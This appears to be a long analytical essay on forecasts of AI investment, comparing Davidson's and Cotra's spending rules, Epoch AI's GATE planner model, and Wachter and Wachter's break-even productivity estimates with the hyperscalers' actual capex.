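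Part of the gap reflects higher prices, which the 22% deliberately excludes. A fairer test starts from the total computing power of the chips sold, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on when funding for larger AI systems might run out, puts growth in computing power per dollar at 1.4-fold a year. If computing power per chip grew at that pace, the number of chips sold grew about 1.8-fold a year. Over two years, that is a 3.2-fold increase, compared with 1.6-fold under Davidson's rule. The continuous growth rate is 58% a year, well above the 40% that would have surprised him.

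Chipmakers beat the limit that Davidson had drawn from wartime munitions and the time it takes to build a factory, most likely because the limit applies to the whole chip industry. In his figures, AI chips brought in about $20 billion of the industry's $550 billion in revenue, less than 4%, so producers could multiply their output many times over by using capacity that had served other products. Davidson noted that the AI chip market was growing at about 30% and that extrapolations had it 15 times as large by 2030, or about $300 billion, but he set this evidence aside because the growth probably came from displacing other chips. Nvidia passed the $300 billion figure in 2026. The limit may still bind later, when there are fewer other chips left to displace.

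With both quantities measured, the agreement on the largest run looks partly accidental.

| Growth per year | Worldwide spending | Largest run's share | Cost of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, after wake-up | 1.25 times | 2.12 times | 2.64 times |
| Observed, roughly | 2.0 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |

The observed share is only the result of dividing 2.5 by 2.0, and the two trends cover somewhat different years, but the contrast with Davidson's model is still large. In that model, a company gets a bigger run mainly by concentrating the world's existing chips on it. In practice, companies bought far more chips and used most of them for other work. OpenAI's compute cost about $7 billion in 2024, so GPT-4.5 accounts for about 6% of a year's bill. The rest went on serving customers, experiments and other models. Forecasting capex from the cost of training runs requires knowing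 this share, and neither rule gives the right value.

Crox's update keeps the rule for worldwide spending and raises only the growth of the largest run's share, because he judged that the boom had not yet led to a meaningful expansion of chip production. He also tested a faster rate after wake-up. The model's 22% rate combines 3% growth in GWP with 19% growth in the share of GWP spent on compute. Raising the 19% to 40% shortened the passage from partial to full automation by only about four months. The model's dates for advanced AI can therefore be accurate even if its investment forecast is very poor, so accurate dates would be little evidence for the investment rule.

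### Were Cotra and Davidson close?

Alexander (2026) judges Cotra and Davidson much more favorably in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February. He writes that they were "pretty close" on willingness to spend and more or less predicted the great expansion of data centers. He attributes the error in their dates to algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. But he relies on Crox, whose figure for spending growth is 2.5 times a year, almost twice Cotra's 1.32.

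The two are measuring different things. Alexander defines willingness to spend as the money that companies will put into chips and data centers, and he counts the length of training runs separately. In his breakdown, growth in physical compute is the product of three factors:

compute = spending × computing power per dollar × length of the run

Alexander puts the product at 3.6 times a year. If computing power per dollar grows by 1.4 times a year, the other two factors, hardware spending and the length of runs, together grow by 2.6 times. That is almost the same as Crox's 2.5, which is the growth in the full cost of a run, but Alexander divides it into two parts. If runs become 50% longer each year, hardware spending grows by only 1.7 times a year, which is not far from 1.32.

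But Cotra's rule forecasts the cost of a training run, which doubles when a company uses the same chips for twice as long. Longer runs therefore count as spending under her definition, and her forecast was well below what companies spent. Her rule does not cover how many data centers the world will build. Davidson's rule does, and its forecast is several times too low.

Alexander is right that algorithms were Cotra's largest single miss, but underestimated compute accounts for almost half of the shortfall, mostly because the money spent on each run grew faster than she expected. She expected spending and computing power per dollar each to grow by about 1.32 times a year, which would make physical compute grow by 1.7 times a year. It actually grew by 3.6 times a year, which is 2.1 times her growth factor. Algorithms improved threefold a year, which is 2.3 times the 1.32 she expected.

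### Spending took off before the threshold

Davidson estimates that about half of the world's $100 trillion GDP is paid to workers, so AI that could readily automate 1% of tasks could add about $500 billion a year. His 6% threshold corresponds to roughly $3 trillion a year.

AI was almost certainly below the threshold when five-firm capex began to climb in 2024. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, with a range from 1% to 10%. Davidson's model assumes that research is easier to automate than other work, and by the time AI can do 6% of all tasks, it can do about 20% of those in AI research, which is twice the top of Crox's range.

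No one measures these percentages directly, and AI may have passed the threshold since. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that AI systems would soon manage tasks that take a person a day. Crox's central scenario has most of society waking up by the end of 2026. Even then, the surge in spending would have come about two years before its supposed cause.

Davidson's explanation of why people wake up holds up better here than his 6% threshold. He thought that investors would act at the latest when AI was producing trillions of dollars a year, and probably much earlier, once impressive demonstrations had made the potential clear. Investors who respond to demonstrations are looking ahead, so 6% may be too late a threshold for them. A rule that ties spending to what AI can already do would not account for investors' expectations.

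Crox offers another reading, in which the spending up to early 2025 did not yet amount to wake-up. He takes Davidson to mean trillions of dollars across the whole supply chain, including new chip factories, whereas companies had announced hundreds of billions, mostly for AI chips. This reading preserves the threshold, but it makes little sense for spending to grow by 50% to 70% a year before wake-up and then by only 25% a year after it.

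### Extrapolations made during the boom

Forecasters who wrote after 2023 could see the boom and project it forward. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did this in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that annual AI investment would rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The five hyperscalers spent $226 billion in 2024 and plan to spend about $795 billion in 2026, so his levels were too low, although the companies' totals include some spending unrelated to AI. His growth rate was almost right, at 1.8 times a year compared with 1.9 for the companies. This comparison covers only two years, and he forecast faster growth after 2026.

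*Slowdown After 2028* similarly projects that, at the current pace, a single training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It calls the first figure "borderline plausible" and the second probably impossible unless AI passes enough new capability thresholds by then. If spending stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as chips improve, by 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55.

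Spending that grows at a constant rate eventually reaches a limit like this. If five-firm capex kept growing by 77% a year, as in 2026, it would reach Davidson's ceiling of 10% of GWP in about 2031, compared with about 2040 under his own rule.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the slowdown would come soon, because larger projects take longer. A lab can rent up to about $30 million of computing power almost at once. Buying chips for up to $1 billion takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. An investment of $300 billion might require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year between the decision to invest and the result.

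Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it by 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The delays move the date to about 2035. This five-year shift comes from letting the delays accumulate along the way. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so a single one-year delay for each would postpone the cluster by only about two years.

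The delays accumulate because, in Epoch AI's view, returns are too uncertain for investors to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. It expects them to pay for a tenfold expansion, wait until the resulting products are on sale, and then decide about the next. Longer construction times lengthen the wait before each decision.

If companies order the next stage before seeing the results of the last, construction times delay the first delivery but needn't slow growth after that. Some companies do order early. Anthropic has already committed to pay for capacity that starts as late as 2031. Builders can also shorten the wait, as xAI did by finishing its Colossus data center in 122 days. Epoch AI acknowledges that case but expects most projects to take much longer. So far, five-firm capex shows no sign of the slowdown. This is only indirect evidence, because the argument for a slowdown concerns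 one lab's stock of compute, and deliveries in 2026 partly reflect decisions made before that argument was published.

### What a good fit can show

A fixed rule that fits the boom is easy to find after the fact. Capex at the five firms grew by an average of 74% a year between 2023 and 2026. At exactly that rate, they would have spent $262 billion in 2024 and $456 billion in 2025. They actually spent $226 billion in 2024 and, counting by calendar year and including Microsoft's finance leases, about $450 billion in 2025. But the rate is calculated from the 2023 and 2026 figures, so only the two years in between are left to test it against. The rule also fits poorly if it starts from 2022, because spending did not grow in 2023.

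Davidson's version, in which spending grows at a slow rate and then a fast one, could also fit 2023 if the switch ("wake-up") came late that year and the fast rate were about 55% instead of 22%. But with two adjustable numbers and only four annual changes to match, it could fit almost any path that turns upward once.

If a rule with its rate fixed in advance predicted spending well, that would show that whatever drives spending has been steady enough to extrapolate, which is useful to a forecaster. It would still leave open how companies decide what to spend, since a steady run of good news can lead forward-looking companies to follow the same path. Cotra and Davidson used growth rates as shorthand after reasoning about what AI would be worth to companies, or how fast factories could supply them.

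The failures are more informative. The 22% figure failed because AI chips could take over capacity from other products, so its failure is better evidence about factories than about how people set budgets. The early take-off is more relevant to budgets, since it suggests that companies did not wait for AI to reach a given level of usefulness. A disappointing generation of AI models would distinguish between the remaining possibilities better than another year of growth. Next year's budget would still rise as usual under a fixed percentage, whereas the next expansion would not go ahead under the step-by-step investment that Epoch AI describes.

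## The GATE model, in which a planner chooses the spending

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), released in March 2025, calculates AI spending from the returns it would bring, whereas Cotra and Davidson fixed the growth of spending in advance. In GATE, investment in chips and research increases the world's effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it). More effective compute automates more tasks, which raises output. A social planner with perfect foresight decides how much of that output to reinvest in AI each year.

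### From money to effective compute

The planner can spend money on computing hardware, research into better hardware, and research into better software. Hardware here includes chip factories and data centers as well as chips.

Let Q be the world's stock of compute, in operations per year, and H be hardware efficiency, the operations per year that a dollar's worth of hardware can perform. *GATE* starts H at 10^18, based on an Nvidia H100 chip at about $40,000. If the planner buys hardware with a normal price of J dollars, then:

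yearly change in Q = H × J − 0.3 × Q

The 0.3 means 30% of the stock wears out each year. Epoch AI based this rate on failures of graphics processors in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

Expanding quickly costs more than the normal price. The full bill, including adjustment costs, is:

spending = Q / (χaH) × [(1 + aHJ/Q)^χ − 1]

Here, a is two years, about the time it takes to build a chip factory, and χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. For ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, GATE uses the standard squared form, which is gentler.

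| Hardware added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost as a multiple of the normal price |
|---|---|
| 30% (replacement only) | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

In a large expansion, the amount of new hardware rises with roughly the fourth root of spending, so a budget ten times as large buys only about 1.8 times as much hardware.

These costs now look far too high. Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year, so buyers must have added more than 100% of the existing stock each year. Under GATE's formula, they would have paid more than ten times the normal price. Component prices rose in 2026, but by far less than tenfold.

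Research raises hardware efficiency at this rate:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_2025)

R is yearly spending on hardware research and starts at $100 billion. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as hardware improves, and λ measures how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. Epoch AI set θ so that efficiency initially grows by 27.5% a year. The last factor falls from 1 to 0 as hardware approaches its physical limit of 100,000 times the starting efficiency.

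The same equation applies to software efficiency, S, which starts at 1, initially grows by 70% a year and has a limit of 10,000. Hardware and software research both have a λ of 0.14, so doubling the research budget makes efficiency grow only 10% faster. Hardware efficiency, for example, would grow by about 30% a year instead of 27.5%.

Effective compute is Q × S, subject to a limit on how much heat the planet can shed, which doesn't matter in the early years. Better software improves every chip already installed, but hardware improvements help only when someone buys new chips.

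### From effective compute to output

The planner divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Training determines which tasks AI can do. GATE starts with 10% of the world's tasks automated. Automating all of them takes a training run of 10^36.5 effective operations, a figure from Cotra's report. The largest run at the start of 2025 had used about 5 × 10^25, which is 11 orders of magnitude less. Letting a system compute for longer on each task can make up for as much as 2.5 of those orders of magnitude.

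By default, the automated share starts to rise only in the last 55% of the distance, measured in powers of ten. With these numbers, AI's capability has to grow by a factor of about 200 before it can do any new task. After that, each tenfold increase automates another 15% of all tasks. The largest training run used only one two-hundredth of the compute that GATE assumes is available each year, so the planner can quickly get close to the point where automation starts to rise by moving most of that compute into training.

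Running the AI systems provides what Epoch AI calls digital workers. The number of digital workers in each task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute needed to match one human. Matching one human takes from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. At the 2025 normal price, the hardware to replace one worker would cost about $30 for a task in the middle of the range and $1 million for the hardest. Better software lowers both costs.

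Human and digital workers then produce the world's output together with ordinary capital, K:

output = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

T is the combined labor supply across all tasks, and A is a constant. The tasks are complements, so those that AI can't do hold back the rest. GATE represents this by averaging labor across tasks in a way that gives most weight to the scarcest:

T = (average of T_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

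T_i is the labor devoted to task i. Suppose AI labor is practically unlimited in every automated task and people move to the remaining tasks. If ordinary capital stays fixed, output is then proportional to (1 − f)^(−1.65), where f is the automated share of tasks. Compared with its level when 10% of tasks are automated, output is about 1.5 times as high at 30%, 2.6 times at 50%, and 38 times at 90%.

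### What the planner maximizes

The planner chooses all spending to make the following total, added up over all future years, as large as possible:

e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, β is a discount rate of 5% a year and n is population growth of 0.25% a year. The parameter η, set at 1.45, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar of it is worth 37% as much. This makes the planner less willing to give up consumption now for a much richer future, but the potential gains from automation are so large that the planner still invests heavily.

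These equations have no exact solution that can be written down, so a computer starts with a guess for every spending decision over 160 years and keeps adjusting the guesses to raise the total. Epoch AI warns that this search can go wrong for some settings, and suggests checking surprising results by changing the settings slightly.

The four parameters that Epoch AI has found most important, according to its documentation, are the compute needed for full automation, the range over which automation takes place, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research. The table also includes three parameters that directly affect the choice between spending now and later.

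| Parameter | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute to train AI for all tasks | 10^36.5 operations | Cotra's comparison with the human brain and evolution |
| Part of the distance over which automation rises | 55% | Studies and forecasts that Epoch AI calls weak evidence |
| Returns to hardware research (λ/φ) | 5.2 | Graphics-processor data from 2006 to 2022 |
| Returns to software research (λ/φ) | 1.25 | Progress in areas such as computer vision and chess |
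| Steepness of adjustment costs for compute (χ) | 4 | Judgment that chip production is hard to expand |
| Discount rate (β) | 5% | Rates used in developed countries |
| Loss of value as consumption rises (η) | 1.45 | Mainly a review of 2,735 estimates |

The paper and the documentation imply different returns to research. The paper gives φ as 0.077 for hardware and 0.32 for software. With λ at 0.14, the returns are then 1.8 and 0.44, compared with 5.2 and 1.25 in the documentation. The difference matters most for software, because progress slows even with rising investment when returns are below 1 and can speed up explosively when they stay above 1. It has little effect on efficiency growth in the first year, which Epoch AI fixed separately, but it affects the future the planner is investing for.

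### A quarter of the world's output

The planner's $25 trillion for 2025 comes from the default settings and is 24% of GWP in the model, according to Potlogea and Ho. In its launch post for *GATE*, Epoch AI wrote that investment in the global compute supply "may exceed 10%" of world GDP, but this is a minimum and seems to cover only hardware. In the same post, it put total AI development at 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which is much closer to Potlogea and Ho's later figure. Neither post explains the remaining difference.

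The launch post describes 10% of world GDP as about 50 times the current level of spending. That implies current spending of 0.2% of GDP, or roughly $220 billion, which is close to GATE's estimate of $200 billion for compute investment in 2024. The planner therefore goes from spending a fraction of 1% of world output to spending 24% in the first simulated year. Adjustment costs do not prevent this jump, because they make hardware more expensive without limiting how much the planner can spend. The five hyperscalers' capex rose by 69% in 2025, a far smaller increase than the planner's, and its level is also far lower.

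It is hard to see how anyone could have raised $25 trillion in a year. Epoch AI sets the capital stock using an estimate that the world saves about 27% of its output, or about $30 trillion a year. In GATE, nearly all of that goes on replacing ordinary capital, since 6.5% of a $450 trillion stock wears out each year. If saving had stayed at 27%, spending $25 trillion on AI would have left about $5 trillion for houses, roads, factories and other machines. The planner can let these run down, or cut consumption, because one imagined household bears all the costs and receives all the benefits. Companies have to persuade millions of savers to provide the money, and many of those savers would not share in the gains.

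### How large the gap really is

GATE's figure of $25 trillion is about 66 times the five-firm total of $381 billion from Wachter and Wachter. Part of the gap exists because only GATE's figure is worldwide and includes research.

A fairer comparison starts from the five firms' calendar-year capex, which is about $450 billion including Microsoft's leases. Smaller American builders add $41 billion, and GATE's starting figures for hardware and software research add $105 billion. The total is about $600 billion, which reduces the gap to a factor of 42.

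This estimate could be too low. It leaves out Chinese companies and includes only $5 billion for software research, based on Epoch AI's assumption of 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each. The $5 billion excludes the compute those researchers use, although much of that is already in the hyperscalers' capex. Chip factories are also partly included, since chip prices help to pay for them. On the other hand, the total includes Amazon's warehouses. Even with a generous estimate of $1 trillion for the world's AI investment in 2025, GATE's figure would be 25 times as large.

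| Planner's assumptions | AI investment in 2025 | Compared with $381 billion | Compared with $600 billion | Compared with $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 24% of GWP, $25 trillion | 66 times | 42 times | 25 times |
| Most benefits of research go to others | Barely changed | About 66 times | About 42 times | About 25 times |
| The same, plus a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks | About 15% of GWP, $16 trillion | 41 times | 26 times | 16 times |

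The gap in hardware is much smaller than the gap in dollars. Under GATE's cost formula, if a buyer who is already doubling the world's stock of hardware each year spends 66 times as much, they get only about four times as much new hardware, and the rest of the money covers the cost of expanding so fast. Those costs look exaggerated, so the planner could probably buy the same hardware for far less than $25 trillion, although lower costs would also make it worthwhile to buy more.

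### Two explanations that the model can test

Companies may invest less than the planner because much of the benefit goes to others. GATE's optional R&D wedge accounts for this by dividing research spending by a chosen number when the planner calculates that spending's effect. Potlogea and Ho set the number to 10 and found that investment in 2025 barely changed.

The test is weaker than dividing by 10 makes it seem. Research spending enters the efficiency equation raised to the power of 0.14, and 10^0.14 is only 1.38. The planner therefore expects research to improve efficiency 28% more slowly, not 90%. (The paper's formula for the marginal return to research leaves out a division by the wedge and, taken literally, would raise that return. The 28% assumes that the simulations work as the paper describes in words.)

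The wedge also applies only to research. A company that buys chips may fail to capture much of the value they create, because competition passes gains on to customers. GATE's planner counts those gains in full even with the wedge. Potlogea and Ho conclude from the small change in spending that uncaptured benefits don't seem to be the full explanation, but they tested only the uncaptured benefits of research.

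GATE's cost formula allows a rough estimate of how much the untested part could matter. The planner buys hardware until the last unit costs as much as it is worth. In a large expansion, the price of the last unit rises with the third power of the rate of expansion, and total spending rises with the fourth power. Spending is therefore roughly proportional to the 4/3 power of the value placed on extra compute. If buyers valued extra compute at one-sixteenth of what the planner does, they would spend about one-fortieth as much on hardware, which would close almost the whole gap between the model's spending and the $600 billion.

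Several moderate discounts could combine to give a sixteenth, so the gap need not have a single main cause. For example, companies might expect to keep a quarter of the value they create, expect that value to be half of what GATE assumes, and think they have only a 50% chance of getting any of it. The product of these is a sixteenth. This leaves out the fact that compute would probably be worth more per unit if there were less of it, so the true discounts might have to be larger.

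Uncertainty is the other explanation that GATE can test. In the default model, investors know that AI will eventually automate every task. Potlogea and Ho replaced this with a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it reaches every task. Together with the wedge, this lowered investment in 2025 from 24% to about 15% of GWP, a factor of 1.6. It would take eight successive reductions of that size to bring $25 trillion down to $600 billion.

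The effect is modest partly because even the bad outcome in this test, in which automation stops at 30%, is very good. By the calculation above, going from 10% to 30% automation could raise world output by about half, or some $55 trillion a year. Many economists expect far less. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from 0.1% to 30%. An investor who took the lowest forecasts seriously would spend much less than one who feared only that automation might stop at 30%.

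The setting also leaves out uncertainty about timing. All the possible futures follow the same path until automation reaches a ceiling, so investors know how much compute each step requires and are unsure only about where the steps end. As automation passes each possible ceiling, investors drop that possibility. In an example in the documentation, they start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80% and a 20% chance that it never stops. Once automation passes half of all tasks, the documentation splits the rejected 50% equally between the other two possibilities, giving 55% and 45%. The paper's rule, which keeps their ratio the same, gives 60% and 40%. This discrepancy doesn't affect Potlogea and Ho's result, because their test has only two possibilities.

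Epoch AI's *impact report 2025* states that over a fifth of yearly output could be reinvested in AI even when investors are uncertain. That share is higher than the 15% for 2025, so it probably refers to later years or more optimistic beliefs.

### Explanations that the model leaves out

Potlogea and Ho list several other reasons why investors might hold back, including that governments might restrict the use of AI or heavily tax unusually high profits. They don't estimate the effects. A tax would reduce investors' returns, as the uncaptured benefits above do. If investors expected to lose half of their returns to it, the cost formula suggests that they would cut hardware spending by 60%, from $25 trillion to $10 trillion, which is still about 17 times the $600 billion. Restrictions might reduce spending less. Epoch AI reports that GATE gives similar results when some tasks can never be automated,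 as long as the automatable share is large enough. Protecting a few professions would therefore have little effect, though rules that delayed AI throughout the economy could have a large one.

Robots are probably a larger omission. GATE treats AI software as a perfect substitute for human labor in every task, including physical ones, given enough compute. But software can't lay bricks or look after a patient without a machine, and the world would have to design, build and pay for billions of these machines. This would slow the returns on compute and make rushing to buy chips less worthwhile. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast about the model, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) argue that full automation would require replacing almost all of today's capital with a different kind. They compare this with the switch to electric cars, which still make up only part of the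 world's fleet.

The list also includes psychological reasons. Investors may dislike bets whose odds they can't estimate, expect the future to resemble the past, or follow what others do. These habits could keep spending low for a while, but they fit the recent boom poorly. Investors have let five companies triple their capex in two years, so they don't seem to strongly expect the future to resemble the past. Following others could also have contributed to the boom, since it makes people invest more when others do.

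The last possibility is that investors see a flaw in the model. If GATE overstates how quickly compute turns into output, the planner's spending is too high by an unknown amount. That error alone could explain the gap between the planner's spending and actual spending, however large the gap is.

### Is the world investing too little?

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as at least some evidence that current investment is too low. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do much of their work. A large investment could pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by even a year. Potlogea and Ho's conclusion also depends on growth in GATE still becoming explosive, meaning more than 30% a year, at around full automation even when the wedge, the uncertainty and a setting that prevents displaced workers from changing tasks are all turned on. They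 add that the harms of AI development count against spending more.

In the same default simulation, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this "extremely unlikely", and Benzell and Fradkin put the probability at around one in a thousand. Low growth in 2027 would not by itself refute GATE, because the 23% depends on trillions of dollars of investment that nobody made. Refuting it would require showing that this investment could not have raised output so quickly.

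Benzell doubts that growth could exceed 20%, even if AI capable of all non-physical work had appeared immediately. He supposes that about a quarter of all work could be automated without new equipment. Companies would have to automate practically all of that work within two years to grow the economy so fast, because new factories and robots could not contribute much by then. Fradkin adds that output in areas such as housing and medical research is hard to increase quickly. They did not run a rival model, but their objection matters for spending because the planner invests $25 trillion in 2025 to get such growth. If the growth took decades, much of the hardware would wear out before it had paid for itself, and the best investment in the first year would be far smaller.

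Epoch AI's view of the model's early spending has shifted. In March 2025, the launch post cited the immediate spending of 20% of world output as an unrealistic prediction and linked it to omissions such as robots. In June, Potlogea and Ho treated a similar figure as a reason to think the world may be underinvesting. They had tested the model further by then but had not added robots or slower adoption, so the earlier objection still stands.

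The robustness is also less impressive than it sounds, because it may reflect the range of settings that the website permits, and Epoch AI describes some of those settings as highly uncertain. Benzell tried the most pessimistic values allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030. He and Fradkin object that a useful model should also allow for a future without a take-off. A user can get closer to such a future by setting a low ceiling on automation, but the main parameters don't seem to allow it. Nothing in GATE's construction made it match actual investment either, and Epoch AI's impact report lists calibrating the model to real-world data as work still to be done.

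Some critics think GATE is too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper, objects in *Comments from Ryan* that the model in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than humans. He ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario and found it much less aggressive than his own median forecast. He also points out that the model omits the compute used for research experiments, which he believes exceeds the compute used for training or for useful work. If he is right, the planner's best investment might be even higher than $25 trillion.

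Potlogea and Ho cite criticism from both sides as a reason to take GATE seriously, but errors in opposite directions need not cancel out, particularly for a single year's spending. Missing robots and slow adoption affect returns in the next few years, while superhuman AI might matter mainly later. A model that is wrong about both could still overestimate or underestimate 2025 spending by a factor of ten.

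Benzell has a more basic objection to letting a planner choose the spending. In GATE, the welfare of one household determines how much the whole world saves. As automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, actual saving would depend on which group spends a larger share of its income, and governments could change it by running deficits. He would rather set the saving rate by hand and let users vary it. That would turn GATE into a rule-of-thumb model like Davidson's. It could be set to match actual spending, but it couldn't show whether that spending was too low.

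Companies could be underinvesting even if GATE's $25 trillion figure is wrong, because they ignore whatever other people gain from their investment. Competition pushes them to spend too much, but Fradkin guesses that this effect is weaker. GATE can't settle whether companies invest too little, because it includes neither rival companies nor harm from AI. A planner who counted the risk of misuse or loss of control might invest less than companies do now, even if GATE were right about growth.

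## What companies must believe for the spending to pay

GATE starts from what AI could do and calculates how much to invest in it. Wachter and Wachter instead start from what the five hyperscalers have spent and will probably spend, assume that managers chose these amounts to make money, and calculate the rise in AI-sector productivity at which the investment would just break even. They put this implied productivity jump at a factor of about 2.7.

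### From $2.45 trillion to a factor of 2.7

Their AI sector invests in the same way as the forward-looking company in the earlier example. With productivity z and capital K, its best capital stock is:

K = z × [(1/3) / (required return + depreciation)]^(3/2)

With a required return of 15% and depreciation of 25% a year, K is 0.76 times z.

Outsiders don't know what return the companies require, but it cancels out of the calculation as long as it stays the same. If investors wanted 25% instead of 15%, K would be 0.54 times z both before and after the jump. The companies would own less capital at every level of productivity, but it would still take a 2.7-fold rise in productivity for them to want 2.7 times as much. If the required return had instead fallen from 15% to 10% during the boom, that fall alone would have justified 22% more capital, and the implied jump in productivity would be 2.2-fold.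 Wachter and Wachter think the required return has risen, if anything, which would make the implied jump larger.

The starting point is an inferred $620 billion of capital in 2022. This is the year's investment of $155 billion divided by an annual depreciation rate of 0.25, on the assumption that investment exactly replaced the capital that wore out.

If productivity jumps by a factor j, the companies want capital of 620 × j. In the simplest version of the model, they close the whole gap in 2024 and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

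spending over 2024–2027 = 620 × (j − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × j

Actual and projected capex for those years comes to 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion, so:

j = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

The model matches this total by construction, but the timing is very different.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, $ billion | 1,202 | 417 | 417 | 417 |
| Actual and projected, $ billion | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

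Wachter and Wachter accept the mismatch because they want an order of magnitude from this step. It matters for the tests below.

After the jump, the companies own about $1,670 billion of capital. To pay for itself, that capital has to earn 40% of its value each year, or about $670 billion after wages and other running costs. Of this total, $420 billion replaces worn-out equipment and $250 billion goes to investors. In 2022, this total was about $250 billion. Jessica Wachter states the same condition more loosely in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026). She says that earnings have to rise by roughly as much as productivity, and that this should happen by 2030.

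### The five companies separately

Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company, as if it alone would survive and all its investment served its own AI program.

| Company | Capex in 2022, $ billion | Capex 2024–2027, $ billion | Implied productivity jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 |
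| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 |
| All five | 155 | 2,452 | 2.7 |

The extremes reflect the starting figures more than what managers believe. Oracle spent so little in 2022 that using its unrounded capex of $4.5 billion raises its result from 6.1 to 6.7. Amazon's figure is low because its 2022 capex was mostly for warehouses and delivery. If AWS accounted for 44% of Amazon's capex in 2022, its ten-year average, and 75% in 2024–2027, the implied jump for AWS alone is 3.1, the same as for Alphabet.

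### Two coin flips after 2027

After the 2.7-fold jump, Wachter and Wachter's model allows for two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a probability of 50%. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty. In The Capitol Forum's transcript, Jessica Wachter says that "the best way to model nobody knows is a coin flip". They did not estimate the probability from data.

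| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI-sector productivity, compared with before the boom | Gain in US GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of GDP | Later capex per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

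The GDP gains follow almost directly from the AI sector's initial size. The sector produced about 3.1% of GDP before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds 1.7 × 3.1%, or a little over 5%, to GDP. The required return affects these gains too, because it moves the initial share between 2.5% and 3.5%. The rest of the economy gains nothing from AI in the model. When a listener asked about this, Jessica Wachter agreed that it makes the GDP figures too low.

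In this model, the yearly probability of a jump can't stay above about 9% forever, because the AI sector's expected growth would then exceed the required return of 15% and its value would be infinite. Wachter and Wachter therefore reduce the probability to 4% a year after the two coin flips. They choose 4% because, with a 2.7-fold jump, it gives the AI sector the same expected growth that US stock prices imply for dividends, about 7% a year. This assumes that dividend expectations for 500 large companies describe the AI sector, which seems doubtful, but the assumption has little effect on the years before 2030.

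Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, considers the moderate scenario the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as tail scenarios, although their combined probability in the model is 75%. The model's 50% chance of a jump in each year is a convention, so readers can reasonably replace it. With a 20% chance, the moderate scenario has a probability of 64% and the singularity 4%, and the expected GDP gain falls from 26% to 12%.

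### Between Acemoglu and GATE

Daron Acemoglu bases his low forecast for AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* on the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on each. He predicts that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his corresponding estimate for the rise in GDP as 1.1% to 1.6%.

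Wachter and Wachter describe the 5% gain in their moderate scenario as "an order of magnitude above task-based estimates". But this compares their gain in GDP with Acemoglu's gain in productivity, and GDP also rises because companies add capital. Their GDP gain is three to five times Acemoglu's GDP gain. In their model, the AI sector produces 93% more with the same labor and capital, which raises the productivity of the whole economy by about 2.9%, a little over four times Acemoglu's maximum. The gap is still large, especially since their gain takes seven years, compared with ten for his.

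If the companies had expected only the 1.1% to 1.6% GDP gain that Acemoglu predicts, they should have spent much less. In Wachter and Wachter's model, that gain corresponds to a productivity jump of about 1.35 to 1.5, which would justify spending $1.0 trillion to $1.2 trillion over 2024–2027. The companies had already spent that much by the end of September 2026, since Fitzgerald puts capex for the first nine months of that year at over $515 billion even without Oracle. The comparison is loose because Acemoglu's gains go to businesses throughout the economy. If AI companies kept only part of those gains, even less spending would pay.

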